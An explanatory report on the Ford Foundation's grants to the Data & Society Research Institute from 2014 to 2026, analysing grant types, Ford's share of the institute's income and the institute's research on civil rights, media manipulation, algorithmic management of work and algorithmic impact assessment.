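# Ford Foundation funding of the Data &amp; Society Research Institute

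## Ford's grants to the institute, 2014 to 2026

The Data & Society Research Institute is a nonprofit research organisation in New York that studies how data, automation and artificial intelligence (AI) affect society. The technology researcher danah boyd founded it in 2013 while working at Microsoft Research, and it opened in 2014. Microsoft provided the founding gift, according to Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance*. ProPublica's *Data & Society Research Institute*, a compilation of the institute's tax returns, shows that its annual spending rose from about $211,000 in the year to May 2014 to $6.7 million in the year to May 2025. Nearly all of its income comes from donations.

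The Ford Foundation, also based in New York, is a private foundation whose stated purpose is to reduce inequality. It held $18.6 billion in assets at the end of 2025 and approved $773 million in grants that year, according to its *2025 Audited Financial Statements and Footnotes* (2026). Ford's Technology and Society programme treats technology as a question of inequality and civil rights. Ford's reasons for the programme include advertising systems that discriminate in housing, jobs and credit, and biased algorithms that send more police into communities of color. An undated snapshot of the programme lists an annual budget of $14 million and 118 grantees.

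Ford describes its grants in terms that have fairly definite meanings. General support, which much of the sector calls general operating support, is money an organisation may spend on anything within its mission, including salaries and rent. Core support is also flexible, but it may go to a named initiative inside the organisation. Project support pays for a stated set of activities. These differences matter at a research institute because most of its money goes on staff. Data & Society spent $5.5 million of its $6.7 million total on pay, payroll tax and benefits in the year to May 2025, according to its *Financial Statements* (2026). Project support pays researchers for work the funder has agreed to in advance. General support can also pay them to work out what to study next, and it can cover costs such as accounting.

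### The grants

The Ford Foundation's grants database dates its first grant to the institute to July 2014. The $50,000 grant was meant to bring civil rights leaders, technologists and researchers together to consider how new data practices affect areas such as policing, jobs and housing. The database lists ten more entries after it.

| Approved | Amount | Term | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
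| July 2014 | $50,000 | Aug 2014 – July 2015 | Collaborations among civil rights leaders, technologists and researchers |
| November 2014 | $100,000 | Dec 2014 – Nov 2015 | Same purpose |
| October 2015 | $180,000 | Nov 2015 – Oct 2016 | Same purpose |
| October 2016 | $500,000 | Nov 2016 – Oct 2018 | Core support for the Data, Fairness and Equality Initiative |
| May 2017 | $800,000 | June 2017 – May 2020 | Core support for the Media Manipulation Project |
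| April 2019 | $13,000 | Apr 2019 – Mar 2020 | Artificial Intelligence Assembly 2019 Workshop |
| August 2019 | $750,000, including $100,000 added in March 2020 | Aug 2019 – July 2021 | General support |
| July 2021 | $596,000, including $246,000 added in June 2022 | June 2021 – Dec 2023 | Core support for the Algorithmic State, a training programme for heads of government agencies |
| August 2021 | $650,000 | Aug 2021 – July 2023 | General support, and core support for the Labor Futures Initiative |
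| April 2023 | $775,000 | Aug 2023 – July 2025 | General support, and core support for the Labor Futures Initiative |
| November 2024 | Listed at $0 | June 2025 – May 2026 | BUILD grant: general support, and project support for institutional strengthening |

The ten grants with a listed amount total $4.414 million, about 0.6% of what Ford approved for all its grantees in 2025 alone.

The $4.414 million total is best read as a minimum, and the true figure is probably somewhat higher, even leaving aside the entry at $0. Data & Society publishes a list of donors by year for gifts above $10,000, and almost every Ford entry on it has a counterpart in Ford's database. The 2015 entry fits Ford's October 2015 grant, one of the two entries for 2019 fits the Ford money for the AI workshop, and the 2022 entry fits Ford's increase to the Algorithmic State grant. The 2018 entry has no counterpart and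 could be either a grant missing from the database or a late payment on an earlier one.

Ford's second grant, approved in November 2014, had the same description as the first, and both amounted to project support. In 2016 Ford moved to core support for a standing initiative on data and civil rights, and in 2017 it gave core support for research on media manipulation. Ford first funded the institute's work as a whole in August 2019.

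Ford moved toward flexible funding, but less completely than the word "general" in its later entries suggests. About half of the $4.414 million, or $2.24 million, went to particular initiatives, collaborations or events. Of the grants with a stated amount, only the 2019 grant was entirely for general support, and it makes up 17% of the total. The remaining third came from two grants, in 2021 and 2023, that combined general support with money for Labor Futures, the institute's research programme on work. Ford's entries don't show how either grant was divided between the two.

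Other foundations also don't clearly separate general support from program support. In July 2018 the Hewlett Foundation awarded $600,000 over three years for the same media manipulation research that Ford was funding, and Hewlett's *Data & Society* lists the type of support as "General Support/Program".

### Ford's share of the institute's income

Spreading each grant evenly over the months of its term gives a rough measure of how much the institute relied on Ford. The 2023 grant of $775,000 ran for 24 months, or $387,500 a year. That is equal to about 6.6% of the institute's revenue in the year to May 2024, which was $5.86 million according to both its tax return and its audited accounts. Two other Ford grants also ran for part of that year, bringing Ford's total to about $512,000, or 8.7% of revenue.

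The same method gives the following results for the eight years to May 2025. The revenue and spending figures come from the tax returns that ProPublica publishes.

| Year to May | Ford money, spread evenly | Revenue | Share of revenue | Share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | $517,000 | $7.18 million | 7.2% | 10.0% |
| 2019 | $373,000 | $6.86 million | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| 2020 | $590,000 | $6.46 million | 9.1% | 10.4% |
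| 2021 | $375,000 | $6.19 million | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| 2022 | $564,000 | $3.29 million | 17.2% | 10.7% |
| 2023 | $556,000 | $5.89 million | 9.4% | 10.1% |
| 2024 | $512,000 | $5.86 million | 8.7% | 8.6% |
| 2025 | $388,000 | $6.61 million | 5.9% | 5.8% |

The 17.2% for 2022 is misleading. Under the accounting rules that Data & Society follows, an unconditional multi-year pledge counts as revenue when the donor makes it, even if much of the cash arrives later. Revenue therefore jumps in years when large pledges come in and drops in between. Spending varies much less because the institute has staff to pay every year, so the last column is a better guide. By that measure, Ford covered between 6% and 11% of the institute's costs each year. Without Ford's money, the institute would have had to cut posts or find another donor, but it probably would not have closed.

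Payment data support these figures. Granted AI's *Data & Society Research Institute*, an automated listing drawn from foundations' tax filings, shows several payments twice. Without the duplicates, Ford's payments from 2021 to 2024 total $2.02 million, which matches the combined value of the three grants it approved between 2021 and April 2023. Ford had therefore apparently paid the $775,000 grant in full by the end of 2024, some months before its term ended.

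The institute has always had large funders besides Ford. The MacArthur Foundation awarded it $1.4 million over three years in 2024, according to the foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute*. That is more than any single Ford grant with a listed amount. The institute relies heavily, and increasingly, on a few donors. Three of them, unnamed in the audited accounts, supplied 46% of revenue in the year to May 2024 and 64% in the following year.

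### BUILD and its end

The grant that Ford lists at $0 came from BUILD (Building Institutions and Networks), its largest effort to give nonprofits long-term flexible money. Ford started BUILD in 2015 with $1 billion and committed another $1 billion in 2021. The usual grant lasted five years and combined general operating support with help in strengthening the organisation itself, according to the Ford Foundation's *Building institutions and networks*. Devex, an international development news outlet, reports that grantees worked with a budget of just two lines, one for each purpose. Nonprofits could not apply. Ford's programme teams picked them from among existing grantees (Root, 2025, *The Ford Foundation's BUILD initiative is over*).

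The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, is one example of what this meant in practice. Its first BUILD grant was worth $12 million over five years, more than its annual budget, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$2 Billion Later, Ford Scraps Its Institution-Building Program* (2025). The group hired its first human resources team along with fundraising and advocacy staff, and consultants from the programme trained its board and tested its budgets against different scenarios. Its assets rose from under $14 million in 2016 to over $26 million in 2024, with help from other foundations.

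Data & Society joined the BUILD programme late. The second round of BUILD grants began in January 2022 and was due to run until 2026, according to Devex. Ford approved the institute's grant in November 2024 for one year, from June 2025 to May 2026. Ford had also made a one-year BUILD grant in 2017, to Upturn, a research group working on technology and public policy, and lists it at $525,000. The short term therefore doesn't explain why the institute's grant is listed at zero.

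The real amount is not yet public. The newest tax return that Ford has posted covers 2024, and the grant's term began in June 2025. The institute's accounts show that pledges donors still owed it nearly doubled, from $2.5 million in May 2024 to $4.9 million in May 2025. Ford approved the grant between those dates, so it may account for some of the increase. But the institute's donor list also shows multi-year grants from several other foundations starting in 2024, and the accounts don't separate Ford's part from theirs. Ford's return for 2025 should show the amount if Ford made a payment that year.

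By then BUILD had ended. In November 2025 The Chronicle of Philanthropy, which discloses that it receives money from Ford, reported that Ford would offer no further round. Darren Walker, then in his last days as Ford's president, explained that this would leave room for his successor, Heather Gerken, to develop her own approach, and that BUILD had achieved its purpose within Ford. When he took over in 2013, 20% of Ford's grants were for general operating support and 80% for specific programmes, and he said those proportions had since reversed.

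Ford's version of the second claim is a little weaker than Walker's. A spokesperson told Root that over 80% of grants were now flexible and multi-year, a figure that included core support as well as general operating support. By that definition, the 2017 grant for media manipulation research would presumably count as flexible, although it tied the institute to one subject for three years. A foundation can therefore reach 80% while still choosing many of the topics.

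Critics mostly accepted that BUILD had worked and asked why Ford was stopping it. Pia Infante of the Trust Based Philanthropy Project, which promotes multi-year grants with fewer strings, had heard of the closure informally and told the Chronicle that it "leaves a gap in the field". Kris Putnam-Walkerly, a consultant to foundations, thought that developing a new strategy would add years of delay. Amber Hamilton, who has led several nonprofits, raised probably the most practical objection. She told Root that when a funder of Ford's size rethinks its model, the uncertainty shows up on its grantees' balance sheets, where other funders read it as risk. Ford replied that it would pay out the remaining $130 million, and that Gerken strongly supports BUILD and plans a "next iteration".

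Hamilton's objection applies fairly directly to Data & Society. Its unrestricted net assets fell from $5.7 million to $3.6 million in the year to May 2025, just before the BUILD grant began. The grant's term ended in May 2026, and no later direct grant from Ford has been found. Former BUILD grantees are eligible for transition help, which can lead to a new grant from another Ford programme or to a final closing grant. Data & Society may still receive one of these, or may already have one that doesn't yet appear in Ford's database.

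### Humanity AI and AI Civics

Ford's money may now be reaching the institute indirectly through Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year initiative that a group of foundations launched in October 2025. Part of the initiative is a pooled fund, which makes grants in the common name of the foundations that pay into it. Humanity AI lists ten founding partners, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Omidyar Network and Siegel, all of which have funded the institute directly.

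On May 12, 2026, the fund announced its first grants, totalling $8 million, to 12 organisations. Ten received $500,000 each. The remaining $3 million went to AI Civics, a new public education programme led by Data & Society. The programme aims to give communities a say in how AI enters their schools, workplaces and public services. In its own announcement, however, Data & Society (2026) reports that it will receive $2 million.

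The gap arises because the institute's first partner in the programme, the Digital Public Library of America, which works with libraries across the country, received its own grant of $1.1 million. Japan's National Diet Library reported the sum in a Japanese-language notice, *米国デジタル公共図書館(DPLA)、Humanity AIから110万ドルの助成金を受領* (2026). The two grants total $3.1 million, which matches Humanity AI's total after rounding. Counting the two organisations separately also brings the number of grantees to 12.

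AI Civics is to run for two years, starting in libraries and then seeking partners among labor organisations, faith groups and schools. It builds on a series of public events that the institute held with the New York Public Library in 2025. Spread over two years, the $2 million comes to $1 million a year, or about 15% of the institute's revenue in the year to May 2025. That is more than Ford's listed grants provided in any year. Because the money is for one programme, it can't replace the general support that BUILD offered.

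Ford's share of the $2 million award can't be determined from either announcement, because neither gives Ford's payments into the pool or divides the award among the donors. Ford was clearly involved, since Lori McGlinchey, the director of its technology programme, speaks for the fund in the press release, but adding the $2 million to Ford's own $4.414 million would be a mistake.

### Independence from funders

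By earmarking money for three years of research on media manipulation, Ford helped decide what some of the institute's staff would work on, even if they wanted to do it anyway. Ford's staff seem to have valued this influence. Walker told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that programme officers had resisted general operating support because they felt it meant losing oversight and control.

General support removes most of that control, but the funder still decides whether to renew. Ford's general support came in two-year grants, so the institute needed a new decision in 2021 and again in 2023, and salaries and rent depended on each decision as well as particular projects. This gives a director some reason to avoid annoying the funder, whatever the grant agreement allows. A longer grant weakens this pressure, which is one argument for BUILD's usual five years. Nothing in the grant records or the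 accounts suggests that Ford used either kind of influence to change a finding, but such documents would rarely show this sort of pressure.

The institute's main safeguard is a gift acceptance policy it introduced in January 2020. Data & Society refuses gifts from donors it cannot identify, though it will keep a donor's name from the public on request. It also turns down donors whose reputation or conduct clearly conflicts with its values, and those whose money might make its work look compromised. Staff consider what else the donor funds and what conditions come with the gift. In its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), Data & Society commits to choosing projects, methods and publications without political or financial influence.

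Microsoft paid for the institute's founding and made its last grant in 2017, three years before the policy existed, so the policy cannot have ended its funding. After the grants ended, boyd, still a Microsoft researcher, remained unpaid president of the board until August 2022 and a director until March 2023, according to tax returns. The policy does not bar all money with ties to the technology industry, since Data & Society includes the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab among its donors for 2024.

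A screen of this kind works best against donors whose interests clash with the institute's, and much less well against a donor that agrees with it. Ford holds that "Technology is never neutral" and that its harms follow existing lines of privilege, while the institute sets out a goal in its annual report of shifting power away from the technology industry. Ford will easily pass a test of shared values, and if anything such a test strengthens the tendency of like-minded funders and researchers to find each other. Ford could affect the research without asking for a conclusion, by funding people who already think the question matters. The institute would then hear less from people who think it doesn't.

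The policy also sets no published limit on how much may come from one donor, or from three. The institute's accompanying donor list gives names and years but not amounts, so anyone looking for the size of Ford's latest direct grant has to rely on Ford's database, which still lists it as zero.

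## Research on civil rights, media manipulation and work

The main subjects named in Ford's grants to the institute are civil rights, media manipulation and work. The civil rights grants came first, and in that early period the institute mostly brought people together and summarised existing research. It did much more original fieldwork on the other two subjects.

### Civil rights

On October 30, 2014, Data & Society held the first Data & Civil Rights conference at the Newseum in Washington, DC. Its co-hosts were The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, and the Open Technology Institute at New America, a think tank. The conference grew partly out of a White House event that March. It covered how the spread of large datasets affected six fields: criminal justice, education, employment, finance, health and housing. The organisers prepared a research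 primer on each.

*Data & Fairness*, Data & Society's overview of this work, credits Ford's "guidance and support" for the conference and lists six other funders. Ford's money probably came from the $50,000 grant it approved in July 2014, which was already running and names the same six fields. Ford approved its second grant in November, after the conference.

In their criminal justice primer, *Data & Civil Rights*, Rosenblat, Wikelius and colleagues (2014) asked what would happen when software learned from the records of a system in which people of color made up 60% of prisoners but 30% of the US population. A program that predicts crime looks for traits that past offenders had in common, but police records reflect whom the police chose to stop as well as who broke the law. White people were as likely as minorities to possess drugs or guns, yet minorities made up the vast majority of people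 whom New York police stopped and frisked. More minorities therefore ended up with criminal records for possession, and a program trained on those records could learn to treat race as a sign of crime.

Even when a risk score leaves out race, other facts about a person can stand in for it. Sentencing tools in some states used unemployment, education, neighborhood and even relatives' criminal history, so a poor defendant could get a worse score than a richer one convicted of the same crime. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation had built a pretrial tool that left out education, neighborhood and socio-economic status and relied mainly on criminal history and pending charges. Rosenblat and colleagues thought a tool like this might help low-risk defendants who sit in jail because they can't afford bail, but pointed out that it would still penalize communities of color because criminal history reflects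 unequal arrest rates.

Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Officials can often override a computer's result, but they may worry about liability if they do so wrongly. In one case in the primer, a licence-plate reader misidentified a Black woman's car as stolen. An officer noticed a discrepancy, but police still held her at gunpoint and arrested her.

The primer also covers ways data could help. In North Carolina, the Southern Coalition for Social Justice used records of traffic stops going back to 2000 to look for racial profiling by police. Rosenblat and colleagues collected no new data, and some of the research they reviewed was limited. For example, they found suggestive but inconclusive evidence that mapping crime "hot spots" reduces crime. They ended with a list of open questions, including whether to ban some factors from risk scores.

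The institute took a similar approach to police body cameras in a February 2015 primer. The police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, had led to calls for the cameras. Small pilot studies had found more polite encounters and fewer fraudulent complaints, but no research showed conclusively that cameras would reduce the deaths of Black men in encounters with police, the problem that had prompted the calls.

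The second conference, on October 27, 2015, dealt only with policing and criminal justice. Upturn, the technology policy group, replaced New America as a host. Police representatives and companies selling the technology attended alongside civil rights leaders, activists and researchers, according to Data & Society's *A New Era of Policing and Justice* (2015). One primer, by Brayne, Rosenblat and boyd (2015), in *Data & Civil Rights*, explained predictive policing, which uses statistics to forecast where crime will happen or who is likely to commit it or be a victim of it. Another covered the risk scores that courts use in bail, sentencing, probation and parole, and juvenile justice. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights accepted in *Data & Civil Rights* (2015) that new technology might build trust in the police, but warned that it could also intensify surveillance of already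 heavily policed communities.

Attendance was by invitation, and the discussion followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule probably made people franker, but readers of the published notes can't tell whether a vendor or a police official conceded a point. Data & Society concluded that police technologies are "often ill-assessed" once in use and described the material it released as "a baby step".

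The institute did not name a funder in its account of the second conference. Ford's November 2014 grant was running at the time and had a matching purpose, so Ford may well have helped pay for it. A third grant for the same purpose began only in November 2015.

In August 2016 the institute joined 16 other groups in a statement on predictive policing, which the American Civil Liberties Union published. The groups called for public audits of each system's effects by race and neighborhood, and argued that police should be at least as eager to use data to find police misconduct as to find crime. Two months later Ford approved its core support for the Data, Fairness and Equality Initiative. That grant covers civil rights concerns "including criminal justice and labor", so Ford named labor as a subject five years before its first grant for Labor Futures.

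### Media manipulation

Researchers at the institute studied how small groups online get their material into mainstream news. *Media Manipulation and Disinformation Online* (Marwick and Lewis, 2017) gave the fullest early account. It came out in May 2017, the same month Ford approved $800,000 for the Media Manipulation Project. The grant started in June, and no funder is named in the report, so there is no basis for saying that Ford funded it. But the report explains the problem that the project went on to study.

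Usually, users of anonymous message boards such as 4chan find or invent a story and spread it on social media. Partisan sites then pick it up, often phrasing it as a question to avoid endorsing it. Once enough people are talking about it, mainstream outlets cover the controversy, and even critical coverage brings the story to a much larger audience. Marwick and Lewis thought news organisations were vulnerable because they had cut staff and fact-checking while competing for clicks. Low public trust made them more vulnerable. In a September 2016 Gallup poll, only 32% of Americans and 14% of Republicans said they trusted the mass media.

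One of the report's case studies follows a hoax from November 2015. Andrew Anglin, who ran the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer, told readers to set up fake Facebook pages for "White Student Unions" at American universities and then contact local media about them. Local outlets reported on the groups, and USA Today repeated the story without scepticism. An anonymous writer then exposed the hoax, but by then it had become a national controversy, and The Washington Post covered it. No real student groups resulted, but Anglin got free publicity for his site.

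Cases like this show fairly convincingly that stories can reach the national news by this route, but not how often they do, because Marwick and Lewis chose stories that had reached it and had no count of the many that presumably went nowhere. Marwick and Lewis also considered it impossible to quantify the effect on the 2016 presidential election.

Their report left open how journalists could cover extremists without promoting them. Whitney Phillips took up that question in one of two reports that Data & Society (2018) released in May 2018, using interviews with journalists to propose better editorial practices. For the other, Francesca Tripodi used ethnography to study how upper-middle-class conservative Christians in Virginia looked for and interpreted news. She found that small changes in the wording of a Google search could produce very different results, which often confirmed what the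 searcher already believed. The institute also published a primer on "data voids", search terms for which little reliable material exists and which manipulators can fill with their own.

Later in 2018 Rebecca Lewis, in *Alternative Influence*, studied how political commentators on YouTube build audiences for one another. YouTube provides no data on guest appearances, so Lewis recorded them by hand from video titles and sometimes from the videos themselves. Lewis used snowball sampling, visiting each guest's own channel to see whom they hosted in turn. The resulting network covered January 2017 to April 2018 and included about 65 people on 81 channels, with audiences from about 10,000 to 2.5 million subscribers. Lewis also watched hundreds of hours of video and analysed the transcripts of two channels in depth.

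The network ranged from mainstream conservatives and libertarians to open white nationalists, with short paths between them. For example, the psychologist Jordan Peterson and the white nationalist Richard Spencer never appeared together, but both appeared with the British YouTuber Carl Benjamin. Lewis argued that viewers could move easily from moderate to extreme channels by following guests. Search results could also lead viewers to the network. Five of the top seven YouTube results for "IQ" came from people in it, some of whom promoted claims about race and intelligence.

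Audiences also influenced hosts. Some channels became more extreme as viewers asked for and rewarded harsher material. YouTube let viewers pay to have their comments highlighted and took a cut.

Lewis's evidence that these people appeared on each other's shows is strong, but the claim that this radicalised viewers is much less certain. A few comments under videos suggest that some people changed their minds or subscribed to a more extreme channel, but Lewis acknowledges that measuring the effect would take more research. Some links in the network are debates or disagreements, although Lewis notes that shared appearances more often reflect social ties or endorsements. Snowball sampling finds people through their connections, so some of the network's density comes from the method. A comparison with left-wing commentators, or with cooking channels, would have shown whether this network was unusually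 dense.

Ford is more clearly connected to this study than to most others. Lewis published it through the Media Manipulation initiative during Ford's grant, and refers readers to the initiative's page for its funders. Data & Society thanks Ford, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the News Integrity Initiative and other donors there. Ford therefore helped fund the programme behind the study, though the share that went to Lewis's work is unknown.

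### The censorship criticism

Conservative critics object that this kind of research encourages censorship. The conservative Capital Research Center says on InfluenceWatch, its website profiling advocacy groups and their donors, that the institute "promotes censorship of online speech". It cites Brian Bradley of the Media Research Center, a conservative press monitor, who wrote about the institute in 2022 under a headline that included "Funded by Leftist Elites".

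The profile first supports the charge rather poorly, with a footnote to a talk on race and technology. It later cites better evidence, a January 2017 post in which Marwick worried that defending free speech "above all other values" could help white nationalists. InfluenceWatch also complains that the institute looks almost exclusively at misinformation from the far right.

That complaint is largely accurate for the two studies above. All four of Marwick and Lewis's case studies concern the far right or Donald Trump's campaign, although Marwick and Lewis also mention liberal activists who spread a distorted story about protesters facing terrorism charges. Studying one side is legitimate, but it can't show whether the other side behaves differently.

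The censorship charge fits some of the work much better than the rest. Marwick and Lewis didn't call for removing content, and warned that proposed remedies for false news were largely untested and might backfire. Phillips's recommendations concern what editors choose to print. But Lewis wanted YouTube to reject material promoting white supremacy even when it contains no slurs. YouTube already reviewed channels for rule violations before giving them awards for reaching 100,000, 1 million or 10 million subscribers, and Lewis proposed that it also consider whom they host and what the guests say. Such a rule could discourage some interviews that challenge extremists as well as those that flatter them.

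Lewis had already answered part of this objection in the study. YouTube shares advertising revenue with these channels and gives them awards, so it isn't a neutral host and has to decide what it rewards. Data & Society similarly presents manipulation itself as a threat to "expressive freedoms and civil rights". Lewis's argument is a good one for withholding money and awards but a weaker one for removing videos, and people who think a large platform should carry all lawful speech have little reason to accept it.

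### Work

The institute's research on work is largely about algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers. Ride-hailing is the usual example because one app can do all of these things. The app offers a driver a trip, sets the fare and tracks the car through the driver's phone. Passengers then rate the driver, and a driver whose average falls too low can lose access to the app. The company has data on every trip, but drivers know only about their own, so a driver whose earnings drop may not be able to tell whether demand has fallen or the company has changed its software.

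Alex Rosenblat, who also worked on the civil rights primers, and Luke Stark described this imbalance in a 2016 paper based on nine months of research on Uber drivers. They concluded that Uber had significant indirect control over how drivers worked, even though it promoted them as independent entrepreneurs. Ford's first grant to name Labor Futures began in August 2021, so it did not fund this study.

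The institute then expanded the research to other kinds of platform work. For *Beyond Disruption*, Julia Ticona, Alexandra Mateescu and Rosenblat drew on interviews with more than 100 domestic and ride-hailing workers in major US cities, according to Data & Society's *Annual Report 2017–2018*. They considered it naive to expect technology to remove entrenched inequalities by standardising work and expanding its scale. Findings about drivers may not apply to domestic work, which takes place in private homes. Rosenblat's book on ride-hailing, *Uberland*, followed in October 2018.

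Both came out during the term of Ford's Data, Fairness and Equality grant, whose stated concerns included labor. Ford may therefore have supported this work before it funded Labor Futures by name, but the timing and subject alone don't establish that it did.

Interviews and fieldwork are good at showing how a harm happens but much worse at showing how common it is. A driver can explain what the app displayed, what they thought it meant and what they did next, which a company's data would not reveal. But suppose 30 of 100 workers report an unexplained cut in pay. Even if researchers had picked those workers at random, the true figure could plausibly be from about 21% to 39%. Researchers who find people through online groups or personal contacts can't calculate such a range, because workers with a grievance may be more willing to talk. Estimating how many workers are affected would require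 a representative survey or the platforms' records.

Since then the programme has moved beyond gig work. Aiha Nguyen examined digital surveillance across workplaces in *The Constant Boss* (2021), and in 2025 Nguyen and Mateescu discussed how employers use the prospect of automation as a threat against workers. Workers who believe the threat may accept worse terms even if the technology never replaces anyone. Nguyen and Mateescu also argued that AI is devaluing caregiving and other kinds of work.

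Two other projects appear in Data & Society's *Annual Report* for 2025. Mateescu, Zoë West and Sanjay Pinto studied how AI is changing the work of fashion models. *The Privacy Trap*, a policy brief published with the labor groups PowerSwitch Action and Coworker, concludes that new AI techniques said to protect workers' privacy fail to do so. Privacy techniques can hide each person's records and still let an employer use patterns in the combined data to set pay or speed up work.

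Ford's second grant naming Labor Futures ran until July 2025, so Ford supported the programme for at least part of the year this work appeared. From June 2025 Ford's support came through the BUILD grant, whose description doesn't mention labor. The institute lists Ford among 23 supporters in its report for 2025 but doesn't match donors to projects.

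## Methods for assessing AI systems in use

The institute's studies of hoaxes and ride-hailing apps mostly described harm after it had happened, but its researchers have also worked on ways to assess an AI system before or during its use. They hold that testing a model alone misses much of the harm, because a model can do harm while working exactly as intended. *Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) uses face recognition as an example. If the software matches the wrong person, police may arrest someone innocent. An accuracy test could warn them of that risk, but it would not show that even software that never makes a mistake can scare people away from protests.

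The researchers therefore take a sociotechnical approach, which treats the software, the people who use it and the rules around it as one system.

### Five abstraction traps

Programmers usually simplify a problem by treating software as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings, which they call abstraction. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that this fails for fairness, because fairness is a property of a court or a workplace and can't be built into one tool inside it. The paper describes five "traps" that follow from this mistake. Its main example is the pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date if released.

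The framing trap is assessing a score without assessing how judges use it. Suppose software recommends jail for 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants, and judges overrule a quarter of those recommendations for Black defendants but half for white defendants. The court then jails 15% of Black defendants and 10% of white defendants, although the software hasn't changed.

Designers fall into the portability trap when they reuse a tool somewhere it doesn't fit. Programmers value code that works anywhere, so they may reuse a method for predicting bad hires to predict missed court dates. Even a score built for one court may not suit another if their local concerns about fairness differ.

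The formalism trap is to assume that a formula can settle what fairness means. Suppose that 50 out of 100 defendants in one group would miss court, and 20 out of 100 in another. In both groups, a risk score labels 80% of these people high-risk, and 80% of those it labels high-risk would miss court. Yet it wrongly labels 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would appear, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%. A similar dispute arose over COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Journalists at ProPublica objected to its unequal error rates, and its maker replied that it was equally accurate for each group. No formula can show which measure matters more. Selbst and colleagues thought a court might care most about false alarms, because those keep people locked up.

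A risk score can change the court that adopts it. "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" calls the failure to account for such changes the ripple effect trap. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as interference by a private company. Defendants who fill in a questionnaire may learn which answers to avoid. At sentencing, a score that predicts dangerousness may draw attention away from rehabilitation, which is harder to measure.

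The last is the solutionism trap, in which nobody asks whether the court needs a score at all. If the aim is to jail fewer people before trial, a court could simply release most defendants charged with nonviolent crimes. Selbst and colleagues advised designers to ask first whether a score is needed, working through the traps in reverse order.

Selbst and colleagues base their argument on earlier research, including studies in which judges followed risk scores inconsistently. They don't measure how often each trap causes harm. They accept that nobody can model an entire court, but suggest including at least one social element, such as how judges respond, and running a pilot study before full use.

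The paper acknowledges funding from the National Science Foundation and Luminate, part of the Omidyar Group, but does not name Ford. Ford's general support for the institute began later that year and can't be traced to individual studies.

### The parts of an impact assessment

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured process for identifying whom an automated system may harm, how it may harm them, and who is accountable. To work out what such a process needs, Moss and colleagues compared five older kinds of assessment, including those for the environment, human rights and privacy. They found ten components common to all five and listed ways each component can fail.

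| Component | What it settles | One way it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of legitimacy | The law or norm behind the assessment | The wording is too vague to enforce |
| Actor and forum | Who must answer, and to whom | A company judges itself |
| Catalyzing event | What triggers an assessment | Companies exploit the exemptions |
| Time frame | When it happens, and whether it is repeated | It comes too late to prevent harm |
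| Public access | Who can read the results | Secrecy or technical language keeps the public out |
| Public consultation | Whose views count | Officials listen and change nothing |
| Method | How assessors study the effects | A checklist replaces contact with real use |
| Assessors | Who does the work | They depend on the company's goodwill |
| Impacts | What assessors measure | A common measure leaves some harms out |
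| Harms and redress | What people can do if harmed | Nobody hears about unexpected harms |

The second component probably matters most. In 2014 the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. It had to hire consultants to study the likely damage to air, water, wildlife and historic sites. The consultants compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The Bureau of Land Management, which could refuse the permit, then took public comments before deciding.

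In 2018, Facebook commissioned a human rights assessment of its role in the violence in Myanmar. Its consultants interviewed about 60 people and published their report, but no outside authority could make Facebook act on it. The report never used the word "refugee", although more than half a million Rohingya had fled the country. Moss and colleagues concluded that voluntary audits can be useful but don't amount to accountability, because nobody outside the company can impose consequences.

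They also distinguish the impacts that an assessor measures from the harms that people suffer. If a hiring program has different error rates for men and women, that difference is an impact, and the harm is that someone unfairly loses the chance of a job. An assessment can measure impacts accurately and still provide little information about harms.

Moss and colleagues decline to recommend one arrangement of the ten parts, and say no single process will suit every use. This makes assessments hard to compare. A city choosing between two products may find that one assessment covered privacy and the other policing. Moss and colleagues reply that any common measure leaves some harms out. For instance, when Menlo Park in California assessed a proposed development, its consultants converted effects on schools and street safety into effects on the city budget. This made the effects comparable, but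 a budget figure is a poor measure of whether a child's school gets worse. Their reply is a good one for a city making one decision, but much less useful to a regulator with hundreds of systems to rank.

Luminate funded the work through the institute's AI on the Ground Initiative, and the National Science Foundation also supported it.

### The toolkit and the San José pilot

Data & Society set up its Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab in May 2023 to try out assessments with the people a system would affect. After 18 months of pilots, the lab produced a toolkit. The latest edition, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit*, came out in May 2026. The institute made it with the GovAI Coalition, through which San José shares its work on AI with other cities.

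City staff can start at any of six stages, from defining the problem to responding to a crisis, but the toolkit recommends starting as early as possible. They begin with the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab's *Outreach Plan*, which helps them find local organisations that serve vulnerable groups, or workers whom the system will affect. The reasoning is based on the example of curb cuts, small ramps that cities built for wheelchair users but that also help people with strollers and bicycles.

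Each group then attends two sessions. The first is a 90-minute introduction to AI. The second presents the system and leaves an hour for discussion, which the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab divides into 10 minutes of first reactions, 15 minutes each on hopes, concerns and expectations, and 5 minutes to close. Participants discuss who should see the data, how long the city should keep it and what protections their community needs. Staff analyse the answers and write a report, which the institute recommends publishing and sharing with the participants.

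The process identifies questions and risks for staff to deal with before launch. It doesn't quantify a system's effects, so it can't show what share of residents would be worse off.

Cost is an obvious objection, since staff need interpreters, an accessible room, childcare, gift cards for participants, payments for community groups and time to prepare. Data & Society replies that an organisation without a large technical team can still do these assessments, and it offers free templates in English, many of them also in Spanish. A department that lacks the resources for one step should look for another way to handle it before cutting it. The templates lower the cost of designing an assessment but not of running one, and a small agency with many systems would have to choose which to assess.

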